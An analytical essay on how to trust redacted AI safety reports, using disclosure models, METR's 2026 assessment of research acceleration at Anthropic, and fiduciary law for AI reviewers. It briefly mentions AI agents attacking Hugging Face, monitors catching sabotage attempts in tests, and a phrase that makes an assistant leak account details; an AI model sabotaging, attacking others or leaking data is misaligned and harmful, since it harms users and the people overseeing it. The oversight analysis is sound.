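*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies managers who may have no news to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. An investor who hears nothing can't tell whether the manager is hiding bad news or has no news. The same reasoning applies if evidence has to stay secret for a good reason that outsiders cannot check, for example because it would help someone make a weapon.

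Suppose a share *q* of the same developers, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, have evidence that must stay secret, whatever their score. Each of the others can choose, and will publish if its score is higher than the score outsiders assume for silent developers. If outsiders judge correctly on average, they assume the true average score of all silent developers. The cut-off *t*, above which a developer chooses to publish, must therefore equal that average.

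The silent developers include the share *q* who have to be silent, with an average score of 50. They also include those who could publish but score below *t*. These make up a share (1 − q) × t/100 of all developers and have an average score of t/2. So

t = [50q + (1 − q) × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [q + (1 − q) × (t/100)]

Multiplying out gives (1 − q)t² + 200qt − 10,000q = 0, and the positive solution is

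t = 100√q / (1 + √q)

If half of all evidence must stay secret, √q is about 0.71 and the cut-off is about 41. If a tenth must stay secret, √q is about 0.32 and the cut-off is about 24. Developers below the cut-off can stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from those with good reasons for silence. The formula also implies that the total share of silent developers is √q, which gives the rest of the table.

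| Evidence that must stay secret | Developers can hide below a score of | Silent developers, as a share of all | Developers who are hiding, as a share of all | Chance that a silent developer is hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

A little legitimate secrecy gives cover to a surprising number of developers. When 1% of evidence must stay secret, another 9% of developers use that as an excuse to withhold evidence they could disclose. Reducing the share that must stay secret from a half to a tenth barely changes how many developers hide evidence, but those who still can are the worst ones, so outsiders have much more reason to be suspicious when a developer doesn't disclose.

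Outsiders in this model are right on average, but they make large mistakes about individual developers. When half of all evidence must stay secret, they assume a silent developer scores 41, whether its true score is 5 or 95. If an independent referee exposed every bad excuse for silence, only developers with good reasons would stay silent, and outsiders would assume a score of 50 instead. This would help the developer with a score of 95 modestly. That developer would gain much more from a reviewer who could see the evidence and publish only the score, provided that outsiders believed the reviewer.

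The calculation assumes that good and bad results are equally likely to need secrecy, which is doubtful for AI. Detailed results showing that a model can help make a pathogen are bad news about the model, and nobody should publish them in full. If bad results need secrecy more often than good ones, silence is a worse sign than the table implies.

### Readers who give silence the benefit of the doubt

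*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer to the truth. In theory, the first player should show every number above 1.

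Players showed high numbers but often withheld low ones. When guessers saw no number, they were not sceptical enough and tended to guess too high. The players who withheld numbers predicted the guessers' reactions accurately, on average. The guessers' mistake persisted most when they did not get repeated feedback on the hidden numbers.

In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose that no evidence has to stay secret, but a third of readers learn nothing from silence and assume a score of 50. The rest assume the true average of the silent developers. If developers care about their average rating across readers, those scoring below 25 stay silent. Their true average is 12.5, so the readers who assume 50 overrate them by 37.5 points on average.

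Most readers of AI safety reports are probably closer to the guessers who got no feedback, since they rarely learn what was behind a redaction. A reviewer should therefore point out a gap and explain how much it matters, rather than hope that readers draw the right conclusion from it.

### When part of the evidence is enough

Outsiders who believe whatever evidence they see can still reach the truth when well-informed parties want opposite things, as Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. Suppose a developer wants a regulator to think its model is safe, and a rival that knows the same facts wants the regulator to think it is dangerous. If the developer shows only the tests that the model passed, the rival gains by showing the ones it failed, and if the rival shows only failures, the developer gains by adding the passes. Neither has to be fair-minded,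 as long as one of them always has both a reason to correct the regulator's mistake and the proof to do it.

It is hard to find anyone with both the information and the motive to challenge an AI developer's report. Competitors have the motive but can't see the evidence. Staff may be able to see it, but they have usually promised to keep it confidential and may own shares in the company. A reviewer could have the information and enough independence, unless the developer decides what the reviewer may publish.

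In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied informed parties who can prove only some of what they know. If the parties' interests conflict and one of them can always disprove another's false claim, a reader can learn the truth by believing a claim unless someone refutes it. The reader needs to know very little about what each party wants.

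A developer might claim that its monitoring system caught all 200 sabotage attempts in a test. A reviewer who is allowed to publish the record of one missed attempt can refute this without revealing the other 199 records or how the monitoring works. A developer could therefore keep most of its secrets and still be open to correction, if the reviewer had the right to publish a small amount of contrary evidence. But the claim has to be precise, because no single record could refute a claim that the monitoring is "robust".

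A developer can sometimes prove a claim while keeping the evidence secret, for instance with a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model achieved a particular score. Such proofs work for claims that can be checked by calculation. But many important claims about AI are judgements based on several kinds of incomplete evidence, and the reader has to rely on whoever made them.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

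In November 2026, METR published a judgement of this kind on how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If AI systems greatly accelerate that development, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly.

METR conducted the investigation for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted on the blog thezvi, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its training methods, figures for training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcounts, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for it. In a few cases,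 Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project accept the doubling, though some disagreed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks most of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that this share is about 80%. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

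METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The public version includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, although METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

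Readers need to know whether the findings depend on the missing material, because some redactions hardly matter. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of it affected METR's conclusions or tone. The gaps in the Anthropic report were far more serious, but a reader who knew only that both reports had gaps could not have known this.

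In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes some of what is missing from the redacted report. She works at METR but was not part of this project and has not seen the unredacted report. Her account and thezvi's points about bottlenecks together show how uneven the redactions are.

| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can see | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
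| Abilities are improving about twice as fast as before | A benchmark index that includes unreleased models | A wide range of other supporting evidence |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration | Staff polls and a summary of interviews | METR's main reasons |
| No major bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | METR's conclusion and its warning that its view kept changing | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

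The doubling is the finding outsiders can check best. It is measured with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic earlier estimated 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders cannot test them, so they have to trust the scores. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the acceleration in other work.

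The public evidence that AI is the cause is much weaker. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Cotra reaches a similar figure with a different calculation. Suppose computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still adds one unit, doubling the total to four requires three from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. She allows for a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of this factor, or four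 to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times.

She takes the doubling from METR and calculates how large AI's help would have to be if it caused the doubling, but her calculation doesn't show that it did. The match with the polls adds a little support, though she considers her figure very uncertain.

The missing evidence matters for Anthropic's own rules. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can use the index to judge roughly whether the pace has doubled, but they have to rely mostly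 on METR to judge whether AI is the cause.

### What the verdict is worth without the evidence

Outsiders can learn little from a published verdict if the developer could have blocked an unfavorable one. METR was able to publish criticism of Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also judged that the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration.

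This is good evidence that Anthropic did not dictate the conclusions, but weaker evidence that they are right. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and some investors may have liked the news that its research was speeding up, so the finding was not necessarily a reluctant admission.

When readers can't see the evidence, how much they can learn from the verdict is limited by the reviewer's reliability. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that AI causes most of the acceleration. If METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the reader should raise the estimate to 63%. To justify 90%, METR would have to reach the conclusion less than 4% of the time when it is false. It is hard to assume an error rate that low, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible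 interpretations. A reader who could see the evidence could look for errors in METR's reasoning instead of guessing how often METR makes them.

### Should the evidence be public?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defends the redactions in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive. He also argues that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though it is still weighing the benefits and drawbacks. He promises a report with the company's own analysis.

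Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more broadly for relying on reviewers. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In the November assessment, the public got the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

Many outsiders share McCandlish's wish to avoid a faster race between AI companies, but few have any interest in protecting Anthropic's lead, which is the aim of McCandlish's other argument. Both arguments can justify removing the same passage, so a reader can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. Both are also plausible reasons to withhold almost any evidence about what makes Anthropic's research faster. In terms of Dye's model, *q* is close to 1 for such evidence, so outsiders can infer very little from its absence.

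A competitor learns more from a description of a new training method than from a rough estimate of how much all new methods together have helped. METR published some rough figures, but according to ETV Bharat, the redactions limited its ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Without seeing the redacted material, outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic could have allowed more disclosure at little risk.

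Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for reviewers simply to certify companies' claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are often too vague to verify or disprove. She therefore wants reviewers to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust reviewers not to lie, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

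Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety practices to repeat them and find out whether they work, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they would probably balance safety and speed differently because they gain less from going faster. Outsiders could also judge the reviewers, so companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

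In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Anyone who understands surveys can assess that criticism if they can see the survey's size and questions. Outsiders have no such way to assess METR's reasons for attributing the later acceleration to AI.

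Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full transparency impossible. METR's report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code METR used. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could. For the Anthropic assessment, by contrast, METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, given how much is at stake.

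McCandlish and Cotra both expect competitors to learn from what reviewers publish. Cotra welcomes this because she is thinking mainly of safety practices, such as how a company monitors its models. McCandlish is thinking of ways to do research faster, so he fears it. Both can be right, so the case for publishing is much stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about the causes of rapid progress, at least where describing a safeguard does not help people get around it.

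When evidence has to stay private, Anthropic could still show the full report to more people. thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain it. By Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning, the most useful additional readers would be people who doubt METR's conclusion and have no stake in Anthropic's success. If they were free to publish any disagreement, other outsiders would learn more from their silence than from an endorsement by someone who already agreed with METR.

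### When a redacted report deserves belief

A redacted report deserves more belief the more of these conditions it meets:

- The reviewer can publish its conclusion without the developer's approval. If the developer can block bad conclusions, outsiders are in the same position as in Dye's model, where they cannot tell a good reason for silence from a bad one.
- The reviewer says that evidence is missing and how far its conclusions depend on it. The experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin suggests that many readers will otherwise give the developer too much credit.
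- Someone independent of the developer can challenge the reasons for redactions. In the worked example, reducing accepted secrecy from a half to a tenth of all evidence lowers the score below which developers can hide from 41 to 24. Under a separate arrangement with Anthropic, Reuters reports, METR can publicly question redactions without revealing what they cover.
- Someone who knows the evidence, and whose interests conflict with the developer's, may publish enough to refute a false claim. Milgrom and Roberts explain why the conflict helps, and Lipman and Seppi why a small amount of proof can be enough. The developer's claims must be precise enough to refute.
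- The published evidence supports the particular claim that the reader cares about. METR's benchmark index is reasonable support for faster progress at Anthropic, but not for AI as the cause.
- The reviewer has published enough evidence in other cases for outsiders to judge how good its judgement is. This is Cotra's argument about evaluating the evaluators, and it matters most when, as in the November assessment, the reader has little else to go on.

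## What difference does it make if the reviewer is a fiduciary?

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust that the reviewer has good judgement and is acting in their interest. Reviewers usually address the second concern by being independent, meaning they have no ties that would lead them to favour the developer. But an independent reviewer may owe no duty to the people who depend on the system. If METR found a serious fault in a model and kept quiet, a software firm that uses the model would probably have no legal claim against METR, even if METR were free of the developer's influence.

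A fiduciary, such as a trustee, company director or solicitor, must be loyal to the people it acts for, and they can take it to court if it is not. If AI reviewers were fiduciaries for users, users would gain this right, which they now lack. Someone would also have to decide which users the reviewer serves, and what it should do when it has promised the developer secrecy.

### What a fiduciary owes

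In the Court of Appeal case *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society* (1996), Lord Justice Millett described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another person in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence. The fiduciary owes that person, the *beneficiary*, single-minded loyalty.

Courts have turned loyalty into two strict rules. A fiduciary must not put itself in a position where its own interests conflict with the beneficiary's, and it must not profit from its position. The beneficiary can waive either rule, but only after learning all the material facts, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025). So a reviewer that owned shares in the developer could not rely on a line in its terms saying that it "may hold investments".

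Fiduciaries normally owe a duty of care as well as a duty of loyalty, and a reviewer can meet one while breaching the other. It might test a model thoroughly but then sell the results to an investment fund, or try honestly to serve users but use a test too badly designed to find the fault. American pension law imposes both duties. The US Code's *Fiduciary duties* section requires a pension plan's fiduciary to act as a prudent person would, and solely in the interest of the plan's members and their beneficiaries.

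Some roles make a person a fiduciary automatically. Otherwise, the person must have undertaken, in words or by conduct, to act only for someone else. In *Hopcraft*, car dealers arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders without fully disclosing them. The UK Supreme Court rejected the customers' claim that these were bribes or secret profits, because no observer could reasonably think that the dealers had stopped pursuing their own interests. It also rejected the idea that power over a dependent party is enough to make someone a fiduciary. According to a report of the case, the court treated such power as a consequence of a fiduciary relationship, not its cause. So even if millions of people depend on a reviewer's work, their dependence doesn't make the reviewer their fiduciary.

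A contract that promises impartiality may not make the reviewer a fiduciary. The judges held that a claim of bribery requires the person who took the money to be a fiduciary, and that a purely contractual duty to give disinterested advice is not enough. If a developer secretly paid a reviewer whose contract promised an unbiased report, users could not bring this claim, though someone might have a different one. The reviewer's position is similar to that of a football referee, whom both teams expect to be impartial but not to help them win.

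A legislature can also protect people from an unfair relationship without making anyone a fiduciary. One of the car buyers, Mr Johnson, won under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was 55% of the total charge for his credit. His documents also gave the impression that the dealer chose from a panel of lenders, when the lender in fact had a right of first refusal.

### What a disloyal fiduciary has to pay

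Suppose a reviewer reads a developer's confidential test results, buys shares in the developer and makes $2 million. The users have lost nothing, so ordinary damages would be zero. If the reviewer is their fiduciary, it has to hand over the $2 million anyway.

The reviewer could not avoid liability by proving that it would have bought the shares anyway. In the UK Supreme Court case *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the defendants had diverted a business opportunity from the companies they worked for. They made a similar argument, that the court should consider whether they could have made the same profit without breaking any duty. All seven judges ruled against them. Lord Briggs explained in the leading judgment that the rule is meant to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that the profit belongs to the beneficiary as soon as the fiduciary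 makes it. A court can still let the fiduciary keep something for its work and skill.

But this rule takes away the gain without adding a penalty. If the share purchase has a 50% chance of being discovered, the reviewer still keeps $1 million on average. In the deterrence condition, the loss *L* would equal the gain *g*, so the expected loss is smaller than the gain unless discovery is certain. Lord Briggs's rule partly deals with this by requiring fiduciaries to reveal such profits themselves, though a dishonest reviewer is unlikely to do so. Damage to its reputation may deter the reviewer more than having to repay the profit.

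A reviewer who stays silent about a fault usually makes no profit that a court could take away. Users would have to claim compensation instead, and show that the silence caused their loss. In *Mothew*, a solicitor acted for both the buyers of a home and their lender. He mistakenly but honestly told the lender that the buyers were not borrowing elsewhere. The Court of Appeal required the lender to show that the solicitor's failure caused its loss.

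Suppose a fault costs users $100,000 a week and lasts for 12 weeks. If a warning from the reviewer would have led the developer to fix the fault after two weeks, the reviewer's silence cost users $1 million. If the developer would have ignored the warning, and users could not have switched to another system, the silence caused no loss and users recover nothing. A reviewer with little influence is therefore hard to sue for keeping quiet. In American pension law, under the US Code's *Liability for breach of fiduciary duty* section, a fiduciary who breaks its duties must personally make good the plan's losses.

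### Fiduciaries that inspect for others

A *trustee* holds property for beneficiaries and must use it in their interest. The property can be a contractual right, so a group of banks that use the same model could set up a trust to hold a right to inspect it. The trustee would then examine the model on the banks' behalf.

The *independent fiduciary* in American pension law is probably the closest existing role to a fiduciary AI reviewer. The law, ERISA, forbids many deals between a pension plan and parties connected to it. An employer selling a building to its own workers' plan, for example, has a reason to ask too much. The Department of Labor can grant exemptions, and according to the Wagner Law Group (2025), many of them require an independent fiduciary. This person has no stake in the employer's side of the deal and must be loyal to the plan.

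The Department may only grant exemptions that it can administer without a continuing burden, and a notice in the Federal Register (1996) links its usual insistence on an independent fiduciary to that condition. In effect, a private person with a duty to the plan's members watches the deal so that the Department doesn't have to. A government with few AI specialists might find this arrangement attractive.

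Wilkes and Gaudreau (2025), in *Retaining an Independent Fiduciary to Address Prohibited Transactions*, note that ERISA does not explicitly define an independent fiduciary, although the Wagner Law Group notes that newer regulations define a "qualified independent fiduciary" for exemption procedures. Wilkes and Gaudreau also describe hiring one as a way for a plan's other fiduciaries to allocate risk. A bank might similarly hire a fiduciary AI reviewer mainly to shift blame to the reviewer.

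### The auditor as public watchdog

Company auditors are not normally fiduciaries for investors, even though investors are the main reason for having them. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered how far an auditor's loyalty to its client goes. The Internal Revenue Service had found $7,830 in questionable payments by Amerada Hess and demanded the files of its auditor, Arthur Young, which included papers identifying weak points in the company's tax position. Amerada told Arthur Young not to hand them over.

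The judges unanimously ordered the firm to comply. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a lawyer must present the client's case in the best possible light, while an auditor acts as a "public watchdog". The auditor, he wrote, must be totally independent of the client and owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public.

The lower court had worried that companies would hide things from their auditors if the tax authority could read the auditors' papers. Burger replied that an auditor who suspects a company of hiding things cannot give its accounts a clean opinion. The auditor has to issue a qualified or adverse opinion, or decline to give one, and investors will notice. An AI reviewer could warn outsiders in the same way without revealing a secret, but only if the outsiders expect a clean opinion and know what its absence means.

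*Arthur Young* was about who may see an auditor's papers. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords addressed the separate question of who may sue a negligent auditor under English law. Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, had published accounts showing a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo bought shares, then took over the company. It later sued the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence, claiming that the accounts should have shown a loss of over £400,000.

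The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care over its share purchases, either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more. It did not decide whether the auditors had been careless. The law requires an audit so that shareholders as a group can supervise the company at its general meeting, not so that individuals can decide what to buy. The judges limited liability for this kind of loss to statements made to a known recipient for a specific purpose that the maker knew about.

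A software firm that relies on a reviewer's public report about a model is in much the same position as Caparo, so under this rule it probably could not sue a careless reviewer in England. A bank that receives a report addressed to it, for the stated purpose of deciding whether to use a model for lending, would have a much better case. Reviewers could therefore give some principals a remedy without becoming fiduciaries, just by stating who may rely on a report and for what purpose.

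### Inspectors and contractors

A government inspector owes a duty of loyalty to the agency that employs them, and the agency serves the public under a statute. People harmed by poor supervision can seldom recover damages from a regulator in England or the United States, partly because judges do not want to second-guess how an agency uses limited staff. A bank examiner who is slow to act may face an internal review, as after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, but depositors would find it hard to win a claim.

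A contractor working under a confidentiality agreement serves whoever signed the contract. This is roughly METR's position when it tests a model under an agreement with the developer. The contract may let the contractor publish, but that does not oblige it to. Publishing is also legally riskier than staying silent, because the developer can sue the contractor for revealing a secret, while users who never signed the contract normally cannot sue over information it withholds.

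### The bond trustee and the special advocate

A company that borrows from thousands of bondholders appoints a bond trustee to represent them, since they could hardly act together on their own. Under the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, the trustee's duties depend on whether the borrower has defaulted. Before a default, the trustee mainly has to do what the bond contract lists, which may be little more than receiving certificates and passing on payments. After a default, it must use its powers with the care and skill of a prudent person managing their own affairs. This keeps the trustee's fees low while nothing is wrong, but it may also give the trustee little reason to look for early signs of trouble.

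Britain uses *special advocates* in some national security court cases where the government wants to rely on secret evidence that the other party may not see. A lawyer with security clearance sees the evidence and argues for that party. After seeing it, the advocate normally needs the court's permission to communicate with the party about the case. By law, the advocate is not responsible to that party. An ordinary lawyer would have to take the client's instructions and normally tell the client what they knew, which would defeat the purpose of secrecy.

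A special advocate works for a party's interests without owing that party a fiduciary's duties. The party relies on the advocate's professional standards and on the judge, and cannot check how well the advocate used the evidence. The advocate may also miss an innocent explanation for a secret document, because the party cannot offer one without knowing that the document exists. A reviewer who cannot describe an AI system's fault to users may similarly not learn how much the fault would affect them.

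### One fault and seven reviewers

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant to banks and pension plans. A reviewer finds that a certain phrase makes the assistant reveal other customers' account details. The reviewer has promised to keep the developer's information confidential, and the developer says a repair will take 12 weeks. Criminals could exploit the fault if they learned the phrase.

A trustee that holds an inspection right for a group of banks owes loyalty to the banks and confidentiality to the developer, and neither duty automatically overrides the other. The trustee can often meet both by telling the banks to switch off the assistant, but not why. If it signed an agreement that forbids even this, the developer may be able to enforce it, and the banks may be able to sue the trustee for signing it.

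If a pension plan is about to buy the assistant from a company connected to the employer, the independent fiduciary reviews the purchase. It can protect the plan's members from this fault by refusing the purchase, but it need not tell anyone what it found, so customers of other plans and banks remain exposed.

An auditor would care about the fault because the developer might have to pay large claims, and would raise it with the developer's managers and board. If they refused to account for it properly, the auditor would qualify its opinion, and shareholders would learn that the accounts had a problem. Shareholders might not learn that the assistant was unsafe, and most of its users wouldn't either.

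An inspector would report to the agency, which might order an immediate repair. Confidentiality rules would usually prevent a bank examiner from warning customers directly. A private contractor would tell the developer and could tell others only if the contract or a whistleblowing law allowed it.

The bond trustee's duties depend on the bond contract. If the contract treats an unrepaired security failure as a default, the trustee must normally notify bondholders and start to act as a prudent person would. Otherwise, the trustee may have no duty to act on the failure. The special advocate would be involved only in an unusual case, such as one in which the government had used the assistant's secret output as evidence against someone. The advocate could tell the judge, but not the person harmed, that the output was unreliable.

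| Reviewer | Must tell | May tell | May not tell | Who can sue over silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee for the banks | The banks, at least enough to protect them | The developer | Outsiders, and perhaps the banks as to technical details | The banks |
| Independent fiduciary for a pension plan | Those who run the plan, at least that it refuses the deal | The developer | Other plans and banks | The plan's members and the Department of Labor |
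| Developer's auditor | The board, and shareholders through its opinion if the accounts are misleading | Authorities that can demand its papers | The public, as to the details | The developer; investors only in limited cases |
| Government inspector | The agency | Other authorities, if the law allows | Usually the banks and their customers | Seldom anyone |
| Contractor under a confidentiality agreement | The developer, if the contract says so | Whoever the contract or whistleblowing law allows | Everyone else | The developer, if the contract required a report |
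| Bond trustee | Bondholders, if the fault is a default | The developer | Usually the assistant's users | Bondholders |
| Special advocate | No one automatically, but their role is to raise it with the judge | The government's lawyers | The party they represent, without permission | Not the party they represent |

The banks' trustee and the pension plan's fiduciary are the only two who must protect people using the assistant, and neither has to publish the fault. Users mostly need to know what to do, and telling them that reveals less than describing the fault. But advice without reasons works only if users trust the reviewer, and criminals would also learn from a sudden instruction to 1,000 banks that there was something to look for.

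### Arguments for a duty to users

The main argument for making reviewers fiduciaries is that independence can erode without anyone breaking a promise. A reviewer may hope for more work from the developer or for a job there, and gradually become less willing to cause trouble. A fiduciary would have to disclose such a hope to its beneficiaries or give up the role. If it did neither, users would have a remedy, which they don't have against a reviewer that is merely supposed to be independent.

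A duty to warn would also make the reviewer's silence more informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a reviewer has found a serious fault. If it would warn users in nine out of ten such cases, its silence reduces the chance to about 1%. If it would warn them in only three out of ten, its silence reduces the chance to about 7%. Users could therefore rely much more on a fiduciary's silence, provided they know about the duty and believe the reviewer will keep it.

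The duty could also help a reviewer negotiate with the developer. A reviewer who owes loyalty to users cannot safely sign a contract that lets the developer block warnings to them, because users could sue. In the earlier example, such a veto tripled the loss needed to deter the developer. A developer that wanted a fiduciary's approval would have to give up the veto, or at least except serious faults from it.

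### Arguments against it

The people who depend on an AI system want different things. Investors in the developer may want to keep a fault quiet until it is fixed, while users want to know at once. Even users disagree, for instance about how strict the safeguards should be. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of police software, whose developers naturally look after the officers who use it, although the community those officers police may have different priorities.

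According to the UK Supreme Court, a fiduciary who must favour some beneficiaries over others fulfils its duty if it decides in a disinterested way, as trustees do when they divide a fund among members of a family. A reviewer who owed loyalty to investors, users and the public at once would therefore only have to be impartial among them. This duty would add little to independence beyond a right to sue, and courts could rarely say that the reviewer had made the wrong choice.

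A narrower duty avoids this problem but can harm people it doesn't cover. If a fiduciary serves one bank, it should help that bank first, even if the other 999 remain exposed. It might advise the bank to quietly stop using the system and have no reason to press the developer for a repair that would help everyone. Warning a few clients early also lets more people learn about a fault before anyone has fixed it. A reviewer with no clients among the users can more easily ask the developer to fix the fault for all of them at the same time.

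Liability may also drive reviewers away. Suppose a reviewer charges $500,000, within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit, and there is a 2% chance that it misses a fault and has to pay $50 million. Its expected liability is $1 million, twice its fee. It would have to triple its price to earn as much as before, buy insurance, or refuse the work. One successful claim could force a small non-profit to close. Other reviewers might protect themselves by warning about everything, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

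A cap on damages reduces the problem. If the reviewer can lose at most $5 million, its expected liability falls to $100,000, a fifth of its fee. It still has a reason to be careful, but users could recover only a tenth of their losses from the reviewer.

A reviewer can also owe loyalty to the wrong party. A law firm that a developer hires to investigate the developer's conduct is a fiduciary for the developer, as the developer's directors generally are. Employees also owe their employer a duty of loyalty, so a reviewer who gained deep access by joining the developer's staff could acquire legal duties that make them less willing to warn outsiders. Users therefore have reason to be wary when told that a reviewer is a fiduciary but not for whom.

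There is also evidence that useful reviewers often have no legal duty to users. Raji and colleagues credit academics, journalists and non-profit groups with some of the most striking discoveries of bias in AI systems. The American standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software for years before it measured differences between demographic groups. After an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, NIST began measuring them and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST already had a public role and technical skill. A legal duty to the people affected might have led it to measure these differences sooner, although the outside researchers did so without one.

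### Making the developer the fiduciary

If loyalty to users is valuable, it might be simpler to require it from the company that runs the system. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, has proposed something similar for online companies such as Facebook and Google, which collect and profit from personal data. He argues that they should be *information fiduciaries* with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users, much as doctors, lawyers and accountants owe special duties to the people they serve because they know a lot about them.

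Under the reasoning in *Hopcraft*, courts would probably not impose this duty just because users depend on these companies, so a legislature would have to create it. The duty would then apply to the company itself, which already has all the information that an outside reviewer struggles to get.

The best-known critics of the proposal, Khan and Pozen (2019), argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that it would solve few of the problems with online platforms, and that solving even those would require weakening directors' duties to shareholders or distorting fiduciary law. Most large American technology companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must serve the company and its shareholders. A social media company earns more when people spend more time on its site and reveal more about themselves, so its directors could hardly give users single-minded loyalty. Doctors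 also charge for their work, but their income doesn't normally depend on selling what they learn about their patients.

Khan and Pozen also fear that if the public believes large platforms owe their users loyalty, it may lose interest in stronger measures, such as regulating the companies' business models or reducing their market power.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) defends Balkin's model against these critics. One natural reply to the point about shareholders is that directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits. A company cannot sell unsafe medicine even if its shareholders would profit, and a statutory duty to users would limit its choices in the same way. This seems right under company law, but it does less to answer the practical objection that the company would be judging its own conduct and would have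 a strong financial interest in interpreting loyalty narrowly.

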